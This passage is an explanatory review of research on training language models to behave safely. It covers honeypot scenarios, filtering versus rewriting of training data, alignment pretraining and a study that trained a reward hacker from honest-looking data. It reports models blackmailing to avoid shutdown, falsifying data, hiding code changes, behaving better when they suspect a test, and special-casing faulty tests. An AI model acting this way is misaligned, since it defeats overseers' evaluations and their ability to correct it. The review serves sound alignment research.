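Changing how the model wrote its responses helped much more. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, generated responses, applied the same judge filter and deleted the instruction before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. This reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

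The model refused to misbehave both with and without the instruction, but the amount of explanation differed. In the ship scenario, which had no added instruction, the model mostly discussed its competing goals and briefly ruled out sabotage. In a transcript with the instruction, the model had a chance to falsify performance data. It listed its ethical obligations, called the performance measure unfair and decided to object through proper channels.

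The scenarios came from the same pool, so most of the improvement probably came from the responses. The instruction may also have changed which scenarios passed the filter, because the filter removes fewer tempting scenarios when the model behaves better. Anthropic repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each data set and got similar results, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the cause, but the mix of scenarios could still have differed.

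### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues then looked for training data that was less like the tests. In their "difficult advice" data, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model what to do. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Anthropic produced the data in six steps:

1. Split Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections for separate prompts to address.
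2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a hard problem of moderately high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt, using guidance on quality.
5. Generate a response under a system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to match that section as closely as possible.

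The guidance for the fourth step dealt mainly with realism and variety. Simulated users too often introduced themselves by name, gave more background than a real person would, and organized it too neatly. Some system prompts also described the model as having information or abilities it plainly lacked.

One example, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, involves a security engineer for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defense that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The engineer asks what the new threshold should be. Claude declines to name a number, asks what caused an earlier automated outage, and suggests letting minor, reversible measures proceed quickly while keeping human approval for serious ones.

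Like the revisions in the original Constitutional AI method, these six steps revise weak responses instead of filtering them out, so hard scenarios stay in the data.

Training on 3 million tokens of difficult-advice data matched the result of training on the 85-million-token honeypot set. After training on the difficult-advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 considered five options in the blackmail test and decided to accept being shut down. It reasoned that people should shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them to avoid shutdown.

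### Rewriting the prompts or the responses

To find out which steps mattered, Anthropic left out one rewriting step at a time.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypots, judge filter only | 15% |
| Honeypots, best added instruction and judge filter | about 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | about 1% |
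| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | 19% |

(The figure for all six steps follows from Kutasov and colleagues' statement that rewriting the responses reduced the rate 19-fold. Elsewhere they say that the data reduced the rate to zero.)

Leaving out the prompt rewrites made no difference beyond the margin of error, but leaving out the response rewrites removed most of the benefit. Training on the unrevised responses improved Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, even though they came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

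This is good evidence that response quality mattered more than polishing the prompts. Both versions asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't show whether the choice of scenarios mattered. Anthropic did not report replacing those dilemmas with ordinary questions, or applying the final rewrite to honeypot responses. The difficult-advice and honeypot data therefore differ both in their scenarios and in how their responses were written.

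One honeypot experiment suggests that scenarios matter. During training, Anthropic added a system prompt that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, followed by a response in which the model behaved well anyway. Kutasov and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment more than training without the prompt, but they give no figure. The model may learn more from a good response when the scenario makes bad behavior more tempting.

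The results also point to a limit of filtering, which can only choose among responses that a model has already written. If most of the acceptable responses avoid the bait without explaining why, even a filter that judges behavior perfectly will leave few explanations in the training set. Rewriting can add them, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations themselves caused the improvement. The rewritten responses may also have differed in other ways, such as length or tone.

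### Training close to the test

Developers use honeypot tests to learn how a model might behave in the many situations they can't test. If they train on nearly identical scenarios, the model may learn to handle those without improving elsewhere. A low score is then weaker evidence about its general behavior.

Anthropic checked for this with an automated alignment assessment, in which one model tests another in a wide range of scenarios. Training on the honeypots did not improve the results. Of the models compared, the one trained on difficult advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behavior, although the comparison used an older version of the assessment.

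Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with that model, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 runs of the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models also differ in size and other training.

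Training on data that resembles a test can still make sense for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. Kutasov and colleagues consider blackmail a symptom of a broader problem, so they want a data set that lowers the test score without resembling the test.

### Adding tools that the task does not need

Anthropic also varied the scenarios in reinforcement learning. The original scenarios contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, usually with no system prompt or a very simple one. Anthropic kept the user's message the same but added descriptions of tools the model could use and longer, more varied system prompts. In some of these prompts, Anthropic tried to describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present.

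Mixing these scenarios with the originals made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant in their results and as substantial in their introduction, so the size of the benefit is unclear. This experiment comes closer than their others to changing only the scenarios, because the requests stayed fixed and the model wrote its own responses. But the tools and system prompts changed together, so either could have caused the improvement.

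The result fits the diagnosis that Claude had seen too few safety scenarios involving tools. But the difficult-advice data worked well without any tool use, so the shortage of tool scenarios was probably only part of the problem. Claude may also have needed practice explaining why a useful but unethical shortcut is wrong.

### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. These teach a model about the constitution without asking it to respond to a scenario. Training on a large set that also included positive stories about AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models were at an earlier stage of training, so their rates are not comparable with the 22% average for Claude Sonnet 4.

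About 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) showed characters setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological themes mattered, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

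The document pipeline ends with a filter that scores each document for consistency with the constitution. Anthropic did not report any training run without this filter, so its effect is unknown.

Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout. This is encouraging, but this training used only tasks intended to make the model less harmful, which are unlikely to undo earlier safety training. Training on unrelated tasks would be a harder test.

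### Limits of the results

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and do not know how the methods will work on more capable models. They can't fully explain why some of the methods work, and they do not expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its rewards. Other companies may get different results with their own models and training systems.

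The tests cover only a few kinds of bad behavior. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on the agent's behalf. A model with a perfect score on the blackmail test could therefore still fail in many other ways.

The original tests may also have become too familiar to newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried two published scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage, on four recent models from three companies. No model took the harmful action, and the paper suggests that developers' training now covers these scenarios. It used only a few runs per model and could not check what the companies had trained on. This problem is less likely to affect Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, because that model's pretraining ended before Anthropic published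 the tests.

### Trying the lesson on other models

Research on smaller open models gives some support to the idea that reasons teach more than examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a deliberately simple experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then measured how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift advice.

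| Training responses | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers after "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| Boxed answers after a neutral sentence | 62.5% |

Stating the rule made the behavior spread almost everywhere. But a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", produced about three fifths of that gain. Other neutral sentences had smaller effects, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why any of them helped. A developer who adds reasons to responses should therefore compare those responses with ones that contain other added text. Kutasov and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

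Two further experiments were closer to Anthropic's. In the first, GPT-4.1 wrote responses that showed concern for animal welfare, then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. A comparison version kept the same recommendations but replaced the welfare reasons with practical ones. Models trained on the welfare reasons showed more concern for animals on new prompts than those trained on the practical reasons. The second experiment taught a model to argue against being shut down, and the responses with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect. Explaining reasons can therefore strengthen undesirable as well as desirable behavior.

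Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites lowered scores on difficult science questions more than training on the student model's own rewrites, although GPT-4.1's versions taught the intended behavior more strongly. Anthropic's difficult-advice experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 as both writer and student, which may have limited the drop in scores.

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether the effects of safety training last. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained on responses written by Claude, then trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. One version lost up to 88% of its earlier improvement on tests of murder and unauthorized self-copying. The other, which had first been trained on documents explaining the intended values, lost at most 39%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the persistence Anthropic saw during safety-focused training may not hold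 for every kind of later training.

### Do contrived scenarios teach models to recognize tests?

A model-written honeypot often contains signs that it is artificial, such as a convenient secret in an email. If training always pairs those signs with good behavior, the model could learn to behave well mainly when a situation looks like a test. In the earlier arithmetic example, filtering similarly made politeness a sign that a request was harmless.

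Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence for this concern. In about 13% of its automated safety audits, it refused or commented in a way that suggested it suspected a test. Anthropic does not fully understand the cause, but expects it is related to expanding safety training to cover behaviors similar to those in the audits. The model made similar remarks during training, mostly in scenarios about high-stakes behavior by agents.

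The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when the institute directly asked them to tell tests from real use. Training may therefore have made the model more likely to think of tests without making it better at recognizing them.

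Anthropic also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity early and late in post-training. On honeypots very similar to its training scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most. When researchers suppressed internal signals related to being tested, misaligned behavior increased in some settings. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Recognizing tests seems to explain some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

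Anthropic then removed several parts of its training that it suspected of encouraging this awareness. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it never trained the model on prompts resembling honeypots and instead used dilemmas that users face. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the two models did so at similar rates, so honeypot training cannot be the only cause. Anthropic suspects that teaching Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind users' prompts also led it to consider whether it was being tested.

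Suppressing signals related to testing had less effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. Two of the three honeypot scores did not change, and blackmail increased slightly in some cases. This fits the idea that training without honeypots made good behavior depend less on recognizing a test. But the methods differed between the two models. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, an outside commentary, also points out that removing the honeypots may not have been the only relevant change. It recommends against using synthetic honeypots for both training and testing.

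Filtering test scenarios can make a model less likely to suspect it is being tested, without any retraining. In its audits of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a filter to reject some implausible messages. Without the filter, the model's score for awareness of being tested was about 25% higher. Models are still especially likely to suspect a test in the honeypot scenarios, so Anthropic no longer uses these as its main evidence about the misbehavior they test for.

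## Why filtering failed to remove traits from Gemini

Anthropic improved Claude's behavior far more by rewriting responses than by filtering them. When Google DeepMind tried to remove unwanted traits from Gemini by deleting the training examples that showed them, the traits often stayed. The company's interpretability team published this work in 2026 as informal research updates, and other researchers have since repeated parts of it on open models.

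### How much SFT matters for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* first examined which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant behavior. The team fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, with no further training, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

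The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and a coding task on which the model could cheat. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The SFT-only models and the production models behaved similarly throughout, so the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

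The post does not give scores for the pretrained models before SFT, so it can't show how much each of the two stages contributes. One reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning may do unusually little for safety. The team warns against applying the result to other model families and expects that it could change in future versions of Gemini.

### Possible explanations

If a model picks up a trait from SFT data, deleting the examples that show the trait should weaken it. In its follow-up on why such filters fail, Google DeepMind considered several explanations:

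- The filter catches obvious examples of the trait, but the model learns it from mild ones that the filter misses.
- The trait passes from teacher to student through data that has nothing to do with it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.
- The model infers what kind of assistant would write the responses it sees, then takes on that assistant's other traits. It might have met this character in pretraining, for example in text about Gemini, or it might piece the character together from the SFT data.
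- The scenarios don't show how to behave in the situation that the test presents, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining. Deleting examples can't fill that gap.
- The scenarios themselves distort what the model learns. A model that trained only on trick questions might behave oddly elsewhere, even if every response was perfect.
- Pretraining has already fixed the trait, and any SFT data would bring it out.

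The idea of an inferred character comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

### Changing the teacher but not the prompts

Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT but other models lack. The first was date confusion, measured as the share of responses in which Gemini doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. The second was blackmail, measured with a modified version of the test that Anthropic used. The third was negative emotion, which a model graded from 0 to 10 after a simulated user repeatedly told Gemini that it was wrong.

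The team drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, whose own SFT version shows none of these traits, and prepared four sets of responses to the same prompts. One set was the original Olmo data, written by two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately and ran the three tests.

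Gemini 3 Flash still showed date confusion and blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not after training on the Olmo responses. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same in both runs, so the responses must have caused the difference.

This is evidence that pretraining had not fixed the two traits, because the same pretrained model could end up without them. It also weakens both explanations based on Gemini's SFT scenarios, since the traits also appeared with Olmo's prompts.

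Subliminal learning also looks unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights, and Anthropic had found that subliminal learning fails when teacher and student have different base models. However, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a teacher's traits pass to a student from a different model family even after the data is filtered for content that expresses those traits. Gemini's responses could therefore still carry some hidden signal.

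A teacher with more of a trait generally produced a student with more of it, but the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual SFT data, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Gemini's prompts seem to contribute, either because they leave the right behavior unclear or because they include situations in which the teacher's responses show frustration. The team did not test which explanation is correct, and changing the prompts necessarily changed the responses too. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Olmo scored much lower on negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

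### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

The team next mixed the Olmo and Gemini responses by choosing between them at random for each prompt. Date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share. Blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini responses, but its results were noisier.

The team then looked for particular prompts that mattered. It found 734 for which the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date, and compared the effect of deleting those prompts with the effect of replacing only their responses.

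| The 734 date-related prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | High |
| Deleted | Olmo responses | Low |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Low |
| Deleted | Gemini responses | High |

The last two rows show the main result. Replacing Gemini's responses to 7% of the prompts removed date confusion, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail, using 540 prompts where either response involved roleplay.

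The formula for the SFT loss helps explain the difference. Deleting the date-related prompts sets their share of the data, q(x), to zero, so nothing in training corrects the model's behavior on them. The model instead applies what it has learned from the other 9,266 Gemini responses. Google DeepMind describes this as adjacent behavior leaking in to fill the gap. Replacing the responses keeps the prompts in the data and gives the model a different behavior to imitate.

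A developer who deletes some examples and sees no change can't conclude that those examples taught the model nothing. If any large enough part of the data can produce a trait, deleting one part will leave the trait in place. Replacing bad examples with good ones can mislead the developer in the opposite way, because the good examples may suppress a trait that came mostly from other data.

The date result is more specific than the blackmail result. The team tried several other subsets, and almost all of them changed the blackmail rate, but none changed date confusion more than its size would predict. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts raised the blackmail rate. Those prompts came from a safety data set called WildGuardMix, and at least one of the two responses to each was a refusal. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional roles, which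 resembles Anthropic's theory that Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story. But if so many subsets can raise the rate, roleplay is probably only part of the cause.

The team calls its results preliminary and chose most of the subsets by guessing what might matter. Olmo almost never mentioned the opportunity for blackmail in its reasoning, so it may avoid blackmail only because it is too weak to notice the opportunity. This is less of a problem for the main comparison, in which every student was Gemini 3 Flash. The student trained on Olmo responses noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but when it did notice, it was the least likely of the students to attempt blackmail.

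### The same test on open models

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with models that anyone can download. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already gone through post-training. Conmy used 20,000 Olmo prompts, of which 844 seemed to involve roleplay.

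| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's responses to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Deleting the roleplay prompts did not reduce the increase, but replacing Gemma's answers to them removed most of it. The teacher and student came from different companies, which again makes ordinary subliminal learning an unlikely explanation. But the effect depends on the student. A pretrained Qwen model that Conmy trained on Gemma's responses blackmailed at most 1% of the time.

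Conmy found a more extreme case with political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts that are sensitive in China. A small pretrained Llama model denied about 1% of them before training on Qwen's responses to the Olmo prompts, and more than 30% afterward. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 responses as sensitive, and a student trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts. Filtering failed because the student was learning the habit from responses about other subjects, though general political content might explain some of the effect.

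Adding data worked where deletion had failed. Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. The student's denial rate fell to roughly 5% when an honest model answered the new prompts, and rose to 48% when Qwen answered them.

Filtering also failed to remove negative emotion. Conmy trained a pretrained Qwen model on responses from Gemma 3, a model prone to distress, after removing 1,011 responses with any sign of negative emotion. The student still expressed more negative emotion than one trained on Llama's responses, although most of it was mild. Running the filter several times and removing every response flagged by any run nearly doubled the number removed but lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. The choice of teacher clearly affected the result here but not for Gemini 3 Flash. The two experiments used different models and somewhat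 different tests, and neither shows why the results differ.

### When filtering works

In its follow-up, Google DeepMind also announced related work from MATS, a research training program. That work appears to be Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviors that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and refusing harmful requests.

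For each behavior, Rosser and Lee scored every training example by how much it seemed to contribute to that behavior. They tried scoring with a model acting as judge, a classifier on the model's internal activations (a probe), and more elaborate methods based on activations and gradients. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and compared it with a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

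Targeted removal rarely did better than random removal. For example, only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for such phrases did not make the model use them less often. Removing all the bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the share of responses with bold text either.

The scoring methods worked on an easier problem, so they were not simply broken. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more broadly. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misbehavior.

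| How examples were chosen for removal | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Here the harmful data came from one source and looked different from the rest, so a judge could find nearly all of it. The model also learned nothing similar from the ordinary conversations. Neither condition seems to hold for an assistant's broad habits.

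Targeted removal clearly reduced only one behavior in the Olmo data, which was refusal. Refusal did not increase at all when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, and it came back when they added the examples their methods had linked to refusal. This helps reconcile their results with the earlier experiments on red-team data, in which a few hundred safety examples or harmless look-alikes changed refusal rates a lot. Refusal seems to depend on specific examples more than most other behaviors do.

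Filtering can remove knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical content from pretraining data. The largest filtered model did only as well in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. A model can hardly learn medical facts from unrelated text, but it can apparently pick up an attitude or a habit that way.

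### Evidence for an inferred persona

The persona explanation would account for much of this. If every Gemini response gives some evidence about what kind of assistant wrote it, deleting 7% of the responses leaves plenty of that evidence. Replacing them instead would add evidence that the assistant isn't confused about dates.

Rosser and Lee's coding experiment gives the idea some support. After training only on coding problems, the model presented both sides of issues more often and gave more liberal answers, although coding problems have little to do with either. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already been trained on examples of assistants with these habits before SFT, because its last stage of pretraining included conversations and worked reasoning. When they started from an earlier version of Olmo that had not gone through this stage, filtering worked somewhat better, as their explanation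 predicts.

However, some of the apparent changes may not be real. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time. A model that has just learned to answer questions will show more of almost any habit that appears in answers.

The evidence does not fit the simplest versions of the persona explanation well. If Gemini 3 Flash had inferred a single "Gemini" character, its three traits should have risen and fallen together, but they did not. Conmy tested whether the Qwen student was distressed because it believed it was Gemma. He removed every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, which stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as negative.

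It is also hard to tell whether the model inferred a persona or learned the trait from mild examples that the filter missed. In both cases the trait persists when examples are deleted but weakens when they are replaced, and Google DeepMind does not claim to know which explanation is right. Conmy's repeated filtering doesn't distinguish between them, because it shows only that one kind of judge kept missing whatever carried the trait.

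People may be no better at finding it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to build 6,575 small data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated way. When they gave machine learning researchers examples from 64 such data sets, the researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%. The search favored data sets whose effects are hard to foresee, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge. But similar problems do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues mention business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

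### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining experiments have also found that adding good data can have a larger effect than removing bad data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

One model was pretrained on data filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. Repeats of other text replaced it. Two other models were pretrained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of it. These documents described AI systems that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. In the test, each model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned.

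| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding documents with good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had been trained on almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high, whereas many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a developer removed only negative discussion.

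The advantage persisted after all four models went through the same SFT and preference training. With a system prompt that encouraged good behavior, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the tests were simple two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once.

Each of these documents is ordinary prose, such as a news article or a story, that describes what some AI did and why. The model learns to predict the whole text and never practices responding to a user, as it does in a training scenario. Filtering the documents therefore changes the descriptions of AI the model learns from, but not the responses it practices, which depend on how the scenarios are filtered.

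In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, training Gemini 3 Flash on documents taught it to name the desired traits much more effectively than SFT did. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the team spent many weeks getting the method to work, later versions behaved better on most of the safety tests.

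The benefit of documents may also fade with further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, and another copy on as many about misaligned AI. Both then went through reasoning training without any safety data. On the original two-choice questions, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did better, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic conversations, the two copies scored about the same, and both did better than a model trained on neither set. On tasks for agents, all three performed alike. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well.

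A small amount of SFT data can reverse the effect of a large number of documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter of rules instead of maximizing profit. The model then trained on 8,192 SFT examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where they conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter lowered that figure to 13%.

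A filter that misses 2% of the bad examples could therefore leave enough to determine how a model behaves, at least when the other examples don't. The damage would also be easy to overlook, because in conversation the model that had switched to pursuing profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the one that followed it.

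## Reward hacking learned from clean examples

Gemini's unwanted traits survived filtering because the remaining responses still carried them. A filter that checks only the final answer can also fail, even when it judges every example correctly. The best-known case involves reward hacking, which the MATS project *Steering RL Training* defines as maximizing a reward function without solving the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

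The usual explanation for reward hacking is that training rewarded similar hacks by mistake. ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model could learn to hack without any such mistake. (The three published under their usernames on the forum LessWrong.)

### Removing the instruction but keeping the responses

1. The team collected coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, and the only way to pass it is to write a special case for it.
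2. GPT-4o-mini reasoned about each problem and wrote a solution. Its system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, or it would not be rewarded. Under this prompt it hacked 28% of the time.
3. For each problem, the team generated ten responses and picked one at random from those that a judge model considered honest. The team then checked the selected responses by hand.
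4. The team deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what was left.

The filter acted on responses. A comparison model was trained with the original system prompt still in place, and that prompt was the difference between the two training runs.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more often than it had before training. The comparison model hacked less often than before, as one would expect after training on honest solutions.

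*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that training on honest responses without the prompt that asked for hacks produced nearly as much hacking as "training normally" on hacks alone. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because "normal" training kept that prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. A fairer comparison is with the model trained on hacks without the prompt, which hacked the most.

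### What the filter left in the data

The judge checked the solution for special-casing, but the model also trained on the reasoning before it. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning traces in the training set, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, then wrote a correct function. Most traces were less suspicious than this one. The team sampled ten at random and considered seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

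The SFT loss has a separate term for the reasoning. For a problem x, reasoning z and solution y, it is

−log π(z|x) − log π(y|x, z).

The filter made sure that y was honest, so the second term teaches the model to finish honestly even after thinking about the tests. The first term teaches it to think about the tests. Such thoughts are a natural reaction to the instruction in the system prompt, so a model trained without that prompt learns to have them unprompted.

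These two lessons have opposite effects on the hack rate, and which effect is larger depends on the model's starting point. Suppose a model thinks about satisfying a faulty test on 5% of problems and hacks in 60% of those cases, for a hack rate of 3%. After training, it thinks about the test on 32% of problems and hacks in 30% of those cases. Its hack rate has risen to almost 10%, even though it is less likely to hack when it thinks about the test. A model that began by thinking about the tests on 80% of problems would have started with a hack rate of 48%, so the same training would reduce its hacking.

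Every other OpenAI model the team trained on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses also hacked more when the system prompt was left out of training than when it was kept. Without the prompt, training raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with.

In its honeypot training for Claude, Anthropic also deleted an instruction after generating the responses, but that instruction encouraged good behavior. In both cases the model seems to have learned the kind of reasoning that the deleted instruction had produced.

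### Other explanations for the hacking

The filter may have removed the problems on which a model would naturally hack. One reader suggested that on the remaining problems, where hacking makes little sense, talking about a hack without carrying it out is about as close to hacking as a response can get. If so, training on such responses would push the model toward hacking.

The team replied that it had drawn ten responses per problem, so it could usually find an honest one even where hacks were common. With ten responses, a problem that the model hacks 80% of the time has an 89% chance of staying in the data, but one that it hacks 95% of the time has only a 40% chance, so the filter probably still removed some of the most tempting problems. But the reader had predicted that drawing several responses per problem would at least halve the effect on other models, and the effect the team measured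 already came from data made with ten. The team did not run a version with one response per problem, which would have tested the prediction directly.

Hacks that the judge missed are unlikely to explain the result. The training set had only 146 examples, so the team could read many of them and search the rest for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had passed, and removed them. The team also first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to tell which was the hack.

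The remaining evidence suggests that the written reasoning is the cause, but the most useful test, training on the solutions alone, is missing. Several readers suggested it, and the team agreed that it would be valuable. If hacking still rose, something other than the reasoning would have to be responsible. Another suggestion was to drop every response that stated an intention to pass the tests. The team guessed that this would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, but did not report trying it.

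Alex Turner, one of the three researchers, thinks the result supports a broader view of reinforcement learning, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A reader pointed out that the experiment supports a narrower claim, that training on written reasoning makes similar written reasoning more likely. Such training need not strengthen the internal process that originally produced the answer.

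The team tested only one kind of coding problem and says that its procedure is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. Still, the result shows that a filter can judge outcomes with perfect accuracy and let through examples that teach the habit it was meant to remove.

### Subliminal learning

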